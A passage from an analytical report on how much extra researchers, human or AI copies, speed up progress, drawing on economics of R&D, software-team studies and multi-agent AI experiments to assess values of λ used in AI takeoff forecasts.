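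A λ of 0.2 would also change how we interpret the best-known evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. The 41-fold fall in American research productivity that Bloom and colleagues calculated depends on a λ of 1. With a λ of 0.2, the 23-fold rise in research effort should have raised the pace of research only 1.9-fold, which leaves a fall in productivity of about 3.3-fold. Most of the apparent decline would then come from crowding rather than from a shortage of easy ideas.

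### Duplication and the social return to research

When λ is below 1, an extra researcher adds only λ times what the average researcher produces. If λ is 0.5, others would have made half of a newcomer's expected discoveries anyway, but the newcomer's employer may still profit from all of them. Duplication therefore gives companies an incentive to do too much research, although they also have an incentive to do too little because some of the benefits go to other companies.

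The economists Charles Jones and John Williams asked which effect is stronger. In *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), they used a conservative estimate of 30% a year for the social return, the gain to the whole economy from an extra dollar of research, and concluded that the best level of R&D spending was at least two to four times the actual level. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2000), they built a growth model that included duplication and several other distortions. Companies in the model typically still did too little research. They did too much only when duplication was strong and interest rates were also high.

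The social return also provides a rough check on λ. Suppose research produces all productivity growth, which is 1% a year, and costs 2.5% of national income. Doing 1% more research for one year costs 0.025% of income and permanently raises income by λ times 0.01%. The return is therefore about λ times 40% a year. A return of 30% implies a λ of 0.75, while the return would be only 8% if λ were 0.2. On this evidence, the average from the meta-regression looks too low.

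The check fails for the highest estimates of the return. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) cites a return of 140% to 210%, which would require a λ of at least 3.5. Research with returns that high was probably much more valuable than average. Innovation Growth Lab also reports that one patent by a grant recipient can lead to three more inventions by other people. The growth equation counts this kind of help in β, so a high social return is compatible with a lot of duplicated work.

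### Why extra researchers add less

A low λ can have several causes, and they would not all affect AI researchers equally. One is that rivals who can't see each other's work may solve the same problem twice. Unusually clear evidence of this comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit their results in a shared archive, the Protein Data Bank, which can keep a structure confidential until its discoverers publish. In *Scooped!* (2025), the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used the archive's records to find teams that had independently completed the same structure before either result was public.

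The losers of these races were only about 2.5% less likely to publish. They were 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received about 20% fewer citations, or roughly 45% of the two papers' combined total. Because the second team still gets much of the credit, scientists have less reason to avoid duplication than they would if the first team got all of it. The second team adds little new knowledge, though it does check the first team's result. Hill and Stein studied only projects that were in races, so these figures don't measure how much of all research is duplicated.

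Competition can also lower the quality of research. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein found that the most promising structures attracted the most competition. Scientists finished them faster, but the results were of lower quality by the archive's objective measures, a loss that would not show up in a count of discoveries. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first.

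λ can also be low because a growing field has to recruit people who are less able or less experienced than those already in it. In the first half of 2020, the number of papers about COVID-19 grew almost a hundredfold. Davidson mentions this surge in the *Takeoff speeds report* and doubts that the new authors added nearly as much as the existing experts. Weaker recruits could lower the measured λ considerably even if no work is duplicated. If every doubling of the workforce brings in recruits half as productive as those already there, useful labour grows only 1.5-fold with each doubling, and λ appears to be 0.58.

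Finally, some problems are hard to divide because some steps have to wait for others. And if the existing researchers are already working on the best ideas, newcomers have to work on less promising ones.

AI copies inside one company would avoid the problem of weaker recruits, because the millionth copy is as able as the first. They would also have no reason to hide their results, so the company could prevent much of the duplication that occurs between rivals. Some duplication would remain, because identical copies tend to have the same ideas and competing AI companies would still repeat each other's work. Problems that are hard to divide among human researchers would be just as hard to divide among AI copies.

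λ could therefore be higher for AI copies than for people. This would also raise r, provided that β stays the same. Suppose that human researchers have a λ of 0.2 and an r of 1, so β is 0.2. If better coordination and equal ability gave AI copies a λ of 0.4, their r would be 2. A low λ in human data would then be a sign that automation could help a great deal, because people had been wasting effort that AI copies would not waste. If the low λ instead came from problems that are hard to divide, automation would bring no such improvement. A single estimate of λ can't distinguish between these possibilities.

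### Where the forecasters' values come from

The table compares values of λ from economics with those in AI forecasts. The last three columns show how much faster progress becomes when the number of researchers rises, before any feedback from better software.

| λ | Where it comes from | Twice as many | 10 times as many | 1,000 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Bottom of the usual range for patents | 1.07 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |
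| 0.2 | Average in the meta-regression | 1.15 times | 1.6 times | 4 times |
| 0.4 | *GATE* | 1.3 times | 2.5 times | 16 times |
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden; top of the usual range for patents | 1.5 times | 4 times | 63 times |
| 0.7 | Davidson's 2023 model | 1.6 times | 5 times | 126 times |

All three values used in forecasting are well above the average in the meta-regression, and Davidson's 0.7 is above the entire range that economists usually cite from Kortum. *GATE*'s 0.4 and Davidson and Houlden's 0.6 are assumptions, though 0.4 is close to the estimate for Stockfish.

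The 0.7 figure has no firmer basis. Davidson describes the *Takeoff speeds report*'s estimates of research investment and its returns as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". Forecasters have since reused the number in their own calculations, which makes it look better established than it is. For example, it has been used to convert a yearly doubling of research staff into a 1.6-fold increase in useful labour.

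A λ of 0.6 or 0.7 is still defensible for AI copies. The rough check from social returns suggests a similar figure, and weaker recruits and rivalry between companies probably account for part of the low estimates from patents. But no one has measured how large that part is, so values of 0.3 or 0.4 are defensible too. Forecasters can at least test how much the choice matters. For example, a λ of 0.1 causes a longer delay in Davidson's 2023 model under conservative settings, according to the online discussion *Increased Parallelization Penalty, All Else Equal, Adds 5 Years to Timeline*.

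### From a doubling to a thousandfold increase

In the table, doubling the number of researchers produces similar enough speed-ups for a λ of 0.2 and a λ of 0.7 that noisy data could hide the difference. After a thousandfold increase, the speed-ups differ by a factor of about 32. If r is above 1 and the same in both cases, the wait for a singularity after such an increase would be about 110 times as long with the lower λ.

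The largest research booms of the past were much slower than the one that automation could bring. Among the Cold War examples in the *Takeoff speeds report*, US spending on space research grew at a continuously compounded rate of 36% a year between 1954 and 1966, a 75-fold increase from a small base. US civilian R&D grew at 17% a year between 1950 and 1966, or about 15-fold. Both booms lasted more than a decade, which gave universities time to train new researchers and researchers time to develop new projects from early discoveries. A company that automated its research might add far more labour within months.

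Even a gradual boom takes a long time to have its full effect. Davidson considers what would happen if spending on chip research began to grow at 17% a year instead of about 5%, and expects a delay of more than ten years before chips improve at the faster rate. The delay is longer when λ is lower. According to the growth equation, the rate of progress would get halfway to its new level after about 12 years if λ is 0.7, and after about 44 years if λ is 0.2. Economists could therefore use past changes in research budgets to help measure λ, if they could find changes unrelated to how promising the field was.

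But a λ estimated from a modest increase in researchers may not hold for a thousandfold increase. Suppose a field has 1,000 equally valuable problems, and each researcher picks one at random and solves it within a year. A hundred researchers solve about 95 different problems, because a few pick the same problem as someone else. Two hundred solve about 181. An economist who compared the two results would estimate λ at 0.93 and predict that a thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 600 times as fast. However, 100,000 researchers would solve all 1,000 problems, only 10.5 times as many as a hundred would.

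Good coordination doesn't remove this limit. A company could avoid all duplication by assigning each AI copy to a different problem, but after the first thousand copies it would have no problems left to assign. In practice, solving one problem often reveals others, and several researchers can sometimes divide a large problem among them, so the limit would rise over time, like the ceiling in Trammell's model. For a workforce of millions, how fast the limit rises could matter more than the λ that economists measure in human research.

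## Parallel work in software and science teams

AI researchers would spend much of their time writing, testing and changing software, so human software teams are a closer comparison than the companies in patent data. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of an operating system at IBM, warned in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which became known as Brooks's law.

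### Brooks's law

Brooks's simplest argument is that some work has to happen in order, just as nine women can't make a baby in one month.

Newcomers also take up the time of the people who train them. Suppose three programmers have nine person-months of work left, enough for three months. Their manager adds two newcomers, and one of the three spends the first month training them. The other two complete two person-months of work that month, and all five then need 1.4 months for the remaining seven person-months. The project takes 2.4 months instead of three, so a team two-thirds larger finishes only 20% sooner. If only three person-months of work had been left, adding the newcomers would have delayed completion from one month to 1.2.

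Training alone therefore delays a project only if the new people join near its end. But Brooks also counted the time needed to divide the work up again and test the result. Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law* quotes a passage in which a manager is tempted to add more people each time a milestone slips. Brooks concludes that the product will be worse, and later, than if the original three people had continued alone with a later deadline.

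The last part of the argument concerns communication. Among n people there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 people have 45 possible lines of communication and 100 people have 4,950. Suppose each person spends 1% of working time keeping up with each colleague. The team's useful work is then:

n × (1 − 0.01 × (n−1))

Output peaks at about 50 people, who get as much done as 25 people who never need to talk, and falls to zero at 101. Growing from 10 people to 20 corresponds to a λ of 0.83, and from 20 to 40 to a λ of 0.59. Beyond the peak, extra people reduce output, which cannot happen in the research production function as long as λ is positive.

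Companies avoid this problem by limiting who talks to whom. If 100 people form ten teams of ten, and the ten leaders also talk to each other, there are only 495 lines of communication. Brooks called his law an "outrageous oversimplification", according to Wikipedia's *Brooks's law*. The law is a good warning about late projects but doesn't provide an estimate of λ.

### Larger projects and faster projects

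Project planners do have numbers. A widely used set of formulas appears in the USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000). The centre, at the University of Southern California, fitted them to 161 software projects. For an otherwise average project, the effort in person-months, PM, and the duration in months, T, are:

PM = 2.94 × S^E

T = 3.67 × PM^F, where F = 0.28 + 0.2 × (E − 0.91)

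S is the size of the program in thousands of lines of code. The exponent E depends on five features of the project, including how well people cooperate and how familiar the product is. With middling ratings for all five, E is 1.10 and F is about 0.32. Because E is above 1, doubling the size of a program more than doubles the effort needed.

The manual also has a multiplier for rushed projects, which raises effort by 43% when a project is finished in 75% of the normal time. The table compares a larger project with a rushed one.

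| Project | Lines of code | Person-months | Months | Average staff | Lines per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 100,000 | 465 | 26 | 18 | 3,900 |
| Twice as large | 200,000 | 997 | 33 | 30 | 6,100 |
| Rushed | 100,000 | 665 | 19 | 34 | 5,200 |

The rushed project has more people than the larger one but produces less code per month. To turn this into values of λ, compare the rate of output, S/T, with the number of people working at one time, PM/T:

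Larger project: λ = (1/E − F) / (1 − F) ≈ 0.87

Rushed project: λ = ln(1/0.75) / ln(1.43/0.75) ≈ 0.45

A larger project has more parts that people can work on separately, so it can occupy a larger team. The team also gets more time, 33 months instead of 26. A rushed project has the same parts and dependencies, and people have to start some parts before others are ready. According to the manual, the extra effort goes into settling the design early and into testing and documenting in parallel at the end.

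Rushing a project also gets less efficient the more the schedule is shortened. Finishing in 85% of the normal time takes 14% more effort, which implies a λ of 0.55. Going from 85% to 75% implies a λ of only 0.36. The manual has no multiplier for schedules shorter than 75% of normal.

For larger projects, λ depends on how well managers run them. The manual's example of a large project uses an E of 1.15, which lowers λ to 0.81. The worst ratings on all five features give a λ of 0.72 and the best give 1.14, so a very well-run project could gain from being large.

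An AI company could use extra researchers to start more projects, for which 0.87 is the better exponent, or to try to finish its most important project sooner, for which 0.45 is better. With a thousand times as many researchers, progress would be about 400 times as fast in the first case and 22 times as fast in the second. Neither extrapolation is safe, because the rushed projects in the manual have less than twice the usual staff.

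An exponent of 0.87 is probably too high for research. COCOMO counts every line of code equally, but a laboratory presumably starts its most promising projects first, so later ones would add less. The 0.87 also comes from inverting a formula that predicts effort from size, which gives a higher exponent than fitting the data to predict size from effort would.

Other studies of commercial software differ on whether large projects are less efficient. In *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*, Comstock, Jiang and Davies (2011) concluded from data on more than 4,000 projects that doubling a team does not halve the time a project takes. A study of 99 projects for the European Space Agency also found that larger teams were less productive. But a study of more than 600 projects at Finnish companies found no significant change in productivity as programs got larger.

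### Opposite answers from open-source software

Open-source projects publish every change their developers make, so researchers can compare a project's output with the number of people working on it. The exponent that relates the two plays the same role as λ.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 projects with 5 to 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, with the number of developers who made them. On average, commits grew in proportion to the number of developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. The effect was weaker in large projects, and they concluded that it occurs mainly in projects with no more than 30 to 40 developers.

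Sornette and colleagues suggest that developers prompt each other to do more, for example when one person fixes a bug in another's commit. A larger group is also more likely to include one of the rare people who do most of the work. Suppose the share of developers who make more than x commits is proportional to 1/x^μ. If μ is below 1, these few people dominate the total number of commits, which grows as the number of developers to the power 1/μ. For the Apache web server, μ is about 0.92, which predicts an exponent of 1.09. The measured exponent is 1.5, so exceptional individuals explain only a small part of the effect.

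Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, reached the opposite conclusion from 58 large and popular projects. They measured output as the number of characters of code developers changed each week, and counted everyone who had made a commit in the past 295 days as part of the team. Total output grew only as team size to the power 0.14, so doubling a team raised its output by 10%. The exponent was 0.25 when they measured output in commits.

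Both ways of counting people are questionable. Sornette's group counted only developers who made a commit in the five days over which it measured output. If a release deadline brings out many developers at once, output and headcount rise together, even if the developers don't make each other more productive. Scholtes's group counted someone who had corrected a spelling mistake nine months earlier as a full member of the team. Output per member then falls when a project attracts casual helpers, even if they don't get in anyone's way. Leaving out people who made only one commit did not change the overall result, but someone who made two still counted as much as a full-time developer.

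In their reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) pointed out that Scholtes's group had studied only projects with more than 50 developers, where their own effect was weak or absent. They also argued that average output per person is misleading when a few people do most of the work.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested the first of these explanations by applying each group's method to the other's projects. The table shows in how many projects output grew faster than team size.

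| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, with all results included | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The choice of method mattered much more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman could reproduce Sornette's results only by excluding all periods without a statistically significant relationship between output and team size, which removes exponents close to zero and raises the average. Scholtes's method has a problem at the start of a project, because a few founders often upload code they wrote earlier. A tiny team then seems to produce a huge amount in a week, which makes later, larger teams look unproductive.

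These corrections narrow the disagreement, but with both applied and all projects included, the two methods still differ by 49 percentage points in the share of projects they classify as growing faster than their teams.

In a later study, *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) chose projects more carefully, drawing 201 from ten size groups so that small projects would not dominate the sample. They also removed unusually large and small commits, and identified developers who used more than one name. Doubling a team reduced output per person by 22% to 30%, depending on how they measured output. Total output therefore rose to between 1.4 and 1.56 times its previous level, giving a λ between 0.49 and 0.64.

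These figures compare teams in which developers work with a similar number of colleagues and edit other people's code to a similar extent. Since people in larger teams tend to edit more colleagues' code, the figures don't capture the full effect of adding people. Team size alone explains less than 15% of the variation in productivity.

The study isn't fully independent, because all three members of Scholtes's group also worked on it. Such results can also depend on the software that extracts the data. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) used four tools to repeat three studies of software developers. The tools never produced exactly the same numbers, and they led to different conclusions in one of the studies, which asked whether developer turnover harms code quality.

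Gote's range includes the λ of 0.6 that Davidson and Houlden assume, but this is weak support because changing more code does not necessarily make software better. For the chess engine Stockfish, where researchers could measure the improvement itself, λ was only 0.39. Open-source headcounts are also a poor measure of hours worked, so COCOMO's person-months are closer to research effort in the growth equation.

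### Large and small teams in science

Studies of scientific teams cover far more projects, but they measure the influence of finished work rather than the speed of progress. In *The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge* (2007), Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi analysed 19.9 million papers and 2.1 million patents. Team papers received more citations than single-author papers, and the gap had widened over five decades. By 2000, team papers in science and engineering received about twice as many. This advantage is per paper, so a four-person paper with twice the citations of a single-author paper has half as many citations per author.

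Wu, Wang and Evans asked what kind of work teams produce. In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (2019), they analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They scored how far each one displaced the work it built on:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its sources, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the sources. A paper that makes its sources obsolete scores close to 1. A paper that develops an existing idea scores close to −1, because later authors nearly always cite it together with its sources.

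As team size rose from one to 50, the typical score fell by 70 percentiles for papers, 50 for software and 30 for patents. Work by small teams also drew on older and less popular ideas and took longer to become influential, if it ever did.

This may not mean that large teams make people less original. Cautious scientists might prefer large teams, and some fields need many people to run their equipment. Wu, Wang and Evans found that differences in topic and research design explained only a small part of the pattern. Most of it remained when they compared the same person's work in smaller and larger teams, so differences between the people who join them can't be the whole explanation. But this comparison doesn't rule out two other explanations. A scientist may pursue a risky idea with one colleague and join a large team when an idea is well established, and funders may give large grants mainly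 to established ideas.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli disputed the score itself in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024), arguing that it falls when reference lists get longer, whether or not science becomes less original. In their analysis, the effect of team size on the score was very small and became positive for teams of eight or more.

Even if large teams are less original, an AI company could divide a million copies of its AI researchers into small groups that work on different ideas, and form a large team only when an idea had proved valuable. The copies' ideas might be too similar for this to work well, but the size of the workforce alone would not prevent it.

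### Which frictions would remain

A company could copy an experienced AI worker, and the copies wouldn't resign, so it would avoid much of the cost of training and turnover. In COCOMO, a team with at most three months' experience needs 1.59 times as much effort as a team with a year's experience, while a team with six years' experience needs only 0.62 times as much. A team in one place also needs about a third less effort in the model than one scattered across countries with poor communications.

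These multipliers are the same for projects of every size, so they affect how much each person produces but not λ. Better cooperation raises λ slightly in COCOMO. If a team with otherwise middling ratings had the manual's best rating for cooperation, λ would rise from 0.87 to 0.91. Removing these human problems would therefore mostly give AI research a one-time boost.

Training has a larger effect on λ when a human team grows quickly. If a company doubled an experienced team by hiring people with three months' experience, and the COCOMO multiplier applied to each new hire, output would rise only 1.63-fold. An observer would estimate λ at 0.70 even if team members did not hinder one another. AI copies would avoid this penalty if they started with the knowledge they needed. An AI agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones would resemble a newcomer, unless other agents had left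 it good notes.

The work would still have to happen in the same order. For example, one copy can't finish testing a program that another hasn't written yet.

Combining the work would also remain difficult. *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* found that as teams grew, the network of developers who edited each other's code grew even faster. In Gote's data, teams that spent more of their time on other people's code were less productive. This may be because changing someone else's code takes longer than changing your own, a possibility that *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) investigates. AI copies might find each other's code easier to understand because they write in a similar style. But two changes that work separately can still fail together, and a hundred simultaneous changes contain 4,950 pairs that might conflict.

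Sornette argues that output can grow faster than the team partly because a larger team is more likely to include an exceptional individual. This reason would not apply to copies of one model, which tend to have similar ideas. But a company could copy its best AI researcher as often as its chips allowed, while an open-source project may not have even one exceptional contributor.

Copies could avoid some misunderstandings by reading each other's complete records, but this doesn't reduce the amount they have to read. If each of a million copies wrote one page of notes a day, a copy would have to read a million pages a day to keep up with the others. Companies would still have to divide the copies into teams and decide what each team needs to know, as they do with people.

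## Experiments with many AI agents in parallel

Human teams are only a rough guide to how well copies of an AI system would work together, but researchers can test the copies directly. They can give the same problem to one, ten and a thousand agents with the same tools and starting knowledge, an experiment no economist could run with people.

To get an estimate of the parallelisation exponent, λ, from such a test, suppose that N agents start with software at level A0 and that their discoveries don't make the agents themselves any better. According to the research production function, the level A that they reach after time t is given by:

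A^β − A0^β = β·δ·N^λ·t

In the fixed-time test that Trammell proposes, the result depends on β as well as λ, because the groups that get furthest also face the hardest problems. Researchers can avoid this by recording how long each group takes to reach the same level. Everything in the equation except N and t is then the same for every group. If N1 agents take time t1 and N2 agents take time t2:

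λ = ln(t1/t2) / ln(N2/N1)

For example, if ten times as many agents need a quarter of the time, λ is 0.6.

The answer also depends on how the experimenters allocate chips. If every agent has its own, computing power for experiments grows along with labour, and the test measures λ. If a large group gets only as many chips as a small one, the test measures α·λ, where α is the labour weight. The lower figure is the relevant one in a software intelligence explosion, where the supply of chips is fixed.

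### Independent attempts

The simplest way to use many agents, known as repeated sampling, is to let each work alone and keep the best result. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues measured how the share of problems a model solves at least once grows with the number of attempts.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one failure says nothing about the next, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1−p)^N. But copies of one model often fail for the same reason. Let b be the chance that a problem falls into a blind spot that all the copies share, and let p be the chance of success on other problems. The chance of at least one success is then:

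(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − p)^N)

With no blind spot and p = 10%, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 65% of the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always does. With b = 50% and p = 20%, a single attempt also succeeds 10% of the time, but at least one of ten succeeds only 45% of the time, and more attempts cannot raise the success rate above 50%. A laboratory that tested only single attempts could not tell these two models apart.

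These figures also hold only if someone can recognise a correct answer. A hundred attempts with a 10% success rate contain about ten correct answers, but a laboratory that picks one at random is right only 10% of the time. Taking the most common answer doesn't help if the copies make the same mistake. When successes are rare, even a fairly good automatic checker may not be enough. If one attempt in a hundred is right, and the checker accepts every right answer and one in a hundred wrong ones, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong, however many attempts the laboratory makes.

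Many research problems have better and worse solutions rather than right and wrong ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, studied 12 such problems in areas including machine learning, formal mathematics and low-level programming for AI chips. Every solution was scored automatically. About 100 agents tackled each problem, each working alone, usually for 12 hours. They used Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters.

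If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in agents therefore adds less than the one before, even though the agents never interfere with each other. On most of the 12 problems, the bell curve overestimated the best score among 100 agents. Fifty agents achieved between 81% and 100% of the gain that 100 agents did.

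Giving one agent more time helped even less. On a task of classifying the nodes of a graph, agents averaged 52.0 points after six hours and 52.7 after twelve, while the better of two six-hour attempts averaged 57.6. In the growth equation, two agents working for six hours would achieve more than one working for twelve only if λ were above 1. But a single agent could presumably have done as well by starting afresh after six hours, so this is evidence that agents get stuck in long sessions, not that parallel work is unusually productive.

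### Dividing a fixed budget

Agents can also share their findings or divide the work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four in 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a form of organisation and a set of tasks. In some teams the agents worked separately. In others they reported to a coordinator, talked to each other, or did both. Each team had the same total computing budget as the single agent it was compared with.

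The table shows how the best and worst forms of team compared with a single agent, averaged over the models.

| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best form of team | Worst form of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
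| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Across all tasks and team structures, the average effect was close to zero. The financial questions were easy to divide because one agent could read company filings while another looked at news and regulation and a third studied the company's operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. A single agent could look up the recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team would assign one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, which left less of its budget for the actual work.

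Teams whose members worked separately did worst on five of the six sets of tasks. This is consistent with the results on repeated sampling, in which extra attempts can never lower the best score, because Kim's group had no checker to pick out the best answer. The system instead joined the agents' answers together, including their mistakes.

Adding agents also tended to lower performance when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that correctly predicted the best form of organisation in 87% of held-out cases but explained only 37% of the variation in performance.

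In the growth equation, splitting a fixed budget among more agents, each working for less time, increases progress only if λ is above 1. Taken literally, these results imply a λ above 1 for financial analysis and below 1 for planning. But the experiments measured success rates on short tasks, not research progress, and they divided a fixed budget, whereas a company that automated its research would add a great deal of labour.

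### Adding agents to a team

Wang and colleagues added labour by setting up teams of agents, in addition to the agents that worked alone. Team members could post results, advice and whole programs on a shared forum, and nobody assigned them work. The table gives average results for six of the 12 tasks. Higher scores are better, but the scales differ from task to task.

| Task | Best of 10 working alone | One team of 10 | Best of 100 working alone | Best of ten teams of 10 |
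|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the nodes of a graph | 69.1 | 79.0 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Writing a computer-checked proof | 12.2 | 23.2 | 19.0 | 54.8 |
| Finding a source of groundwater pollution | 79.9 | 76.5 | 89.3 | 109.0 |
| Speeding up part of a language model | 11.2 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 16.5 |
| Speeding up a vision network | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.3 | 8.3 |
| Writing a program that generates one token at a time | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

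The best of ten teams scored 27% higher on average over the 12 tasks than the best of 100 agents working alone. Sharing helped most with the proof, where agents working alone rarely made much progress. It didn't help with the token-generating program, because almost every attempt failed and the agents had little to share.

On all four tasks where the group tried a single team of 100 agents, ten separate teams of ten beat it by 8% to 30%, and the single team's score fell as it grew from 64 to 100. Agents on a forum copy each other quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. This spreads good ideas through a small team, but it can lead a large one to settle on a single approach too early. The evidence on large teams is limited, since the group ran only one or two teams of 100 per task. The forum's index also listed only the newest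 100 posts and unread ones, out of thousands. A better forum, which would count as parallelisation technology in Trammell's sense, might make larger teams worthwhile.

The vision network allows a rough estimate of λ, because its score is the factor by which the agents speed up a program, so every attempt starts at 1. A single agent averaged a 3.6-fold speed-up and a team of ten averaged 6.7-fold. If β is 1, this implies a λ of 0.35. The estimate falls to 0.17 if β is close to zero and rises to 0.58 if β is 2, so a test with a fixed deadline can't determine λ unless β is known. Whatever β is, the returns fell with scale. If β is 1, going from one team of ten to the best of ten such teams implies a λ of only 0.11. Each agent also had its own chip for testing, so the returns to labour would probably be lower on fixed hardware.

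Teammates may help more capable models less on a given task. When the group repeated eight of the tasks with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a stronger model, teams beat a single agent at every budget on only three. On some of the others, a single agent came close to the highest score anyone reached. But research problems presumably get harder as models improve, so this need not lower λ for AI research.

The group also tried teams in which one agent, the coordinator, assigned all the work to the others. On all three tasks with reported results, these teams did worse than agents working alone, because the workers had to wait for the coordinator and could share discoveries only through it. In Kim's experiments, by contrast, teams with a coordinator did best at financial analysis. A coordinator seems to help when the parts of a problem are obvious from the start, but to hinder agents that have to discover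 what works.

### Larger groups and AI research

*Agensh* (2026) tested groups of up to 1,024 agents on rebuilding existing software. Given six hours to recreate pandoc, which converts documents between formats, one agent passed 34% of the tests, 128 agents passed 51% and 1,024 passed 55%. Across five programs, going from one agent to 128 raised the average pass rate by about 9 percentage points, a relative increase of roughly half.

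The same experiment recorded how long some of the groups took to pass 30% of pandoc's tests, which is the measurement that gives λ without β:

| Agents | Checkpoint at which they had passed 30% | λ compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 90 minutes | |
| 32 | 60 minutes | 0.29 |
| 128 | 30 minutes | 0.5 |

Over the whole range, 16 times as many agents were three times as fast, so λ is about 0.4. This matches the estimate for the chess engine Stockfish and the value that *GATE* assumes, but it is imprecise because each group passed the threshold at an unknown time before the checkpoint that recorded it. The largest group could have been only twice as fast as the smallest, for a λ of 0.25, or considerably more than three times as fast. The experiment also covered only one program, which already existed, and the agents had tests to check whether they had recreated it correctly.

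Adding agents may increase the number of tokens each one uses even while the extra agents are still useful. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that agents building web applications used the fewest tokens each in groups of about eight, and more in larger groups. This result concerns token use rather than speed, so it doesn't give a value for λ, but on fixed hardware the extra tokens would leave less computing power for experiments.

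λ may also fall as the group grows. *AIRA_2* (2026), which studied AI research agents, describes their performance, P, with a formula that includes the number of agents, N, and the time they have, t:

P = 100·g / (g + 1), where g = a·log(b·t + 1)·log(c·N + 1)

Here a, b and c are constants that depend on the task. If b and c are both 1, values chosen only for illustration, and 10 agents need 100 hours to reach a certain score, then 100 agents need 10 hours, 1,000 need 4.0 and 10,000 need 2.3. This means λ is 1 for the first tenfold increase in agents, 0.40 for the second and 0.23 for the third. The researchers chose this kind of formula partly because they wanted performance to level off as agents or time increased, so the fall in λ is partly an assumption. But if the formula is right, an estimate from a few dozen agents would greatly overstate what millions could do.

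Experiments on AI research itself are mostly too small to test this. Trammell suggests NanoGPT speed-training, which would suit a test with a fixed target because the aim is to train a tiny language model to a set accuracy on eight chips as fast as possible. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used the task to compare two ways of training an agent, rather than groups of agents of different sizes.

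*AutoScientists* (2026) used a similar task in which each experiment was a five-minute training run on one chip. The agents organised themselves into three teams, which worked on the model's architecture, its training schedule and its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's weights). They found seven improvements across these and other areas, while the single agent they competed with could pursue only one direction at a time. This result is encouraging for parallel research because it suggests that several different kinds of improvement to a small model are available at once, though it doesn't show how many teams would have been too many.

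The most realistic of these projects is *Athanor* (2026), in which four agents turned a raw language model with four billion parameters into a general-purpose assistant. They took 104 hours, ran 500 jobs and spent about $12,000 on chips and running the agents. Their model scored 48.2 on tests they had not used during development, compared with 47.9 for the model developer's own release. The agents settled early on one recipe and mostly recombined known methods. If larger groups also settle early, as the forum teams did, extra agents would mainly refine the same recipe, but a single team of four does not provide enough data to calculate λ.

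*AI-Supervisor* (2026) varied the number of agents that looked for gaps in existing research. The average quality of the gaps they found was highest with three agents and slightly lower with five or seven. However, the agents had to agree on each gap, so adding agents made the selection stricter rather than the search faster. *ENPIRE* (2026) measured speed and found that the time needed to find a good way of training a robot fell sharply as the number of agents grew. But each new agent came with its own robot, whereas a software company with fixed hardware would add agents without adding hardware for their experiments.

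### Two enormous proofs

The largest successes of AI teams so far are in mathematics. In August 2026 dozens of copies of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. According to Anthropic, the copies produced about six billion tokens and 13 million lines of code, and a researcher occasionally told them which parts to finish first.

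Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of what they had already done. They also duplicated each other's work, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that built Prove2Me, the platform the agents later used. Prove2Me maps all the statements that the proof needs and how they depend on each other. Any agent can split a statement into smaller ones, and the others can look up which pieces still need a proof. The model's mathematical ability was evidently not enough without a way to divide the work, which supports Trammell's view that coordination technology is a separate input.

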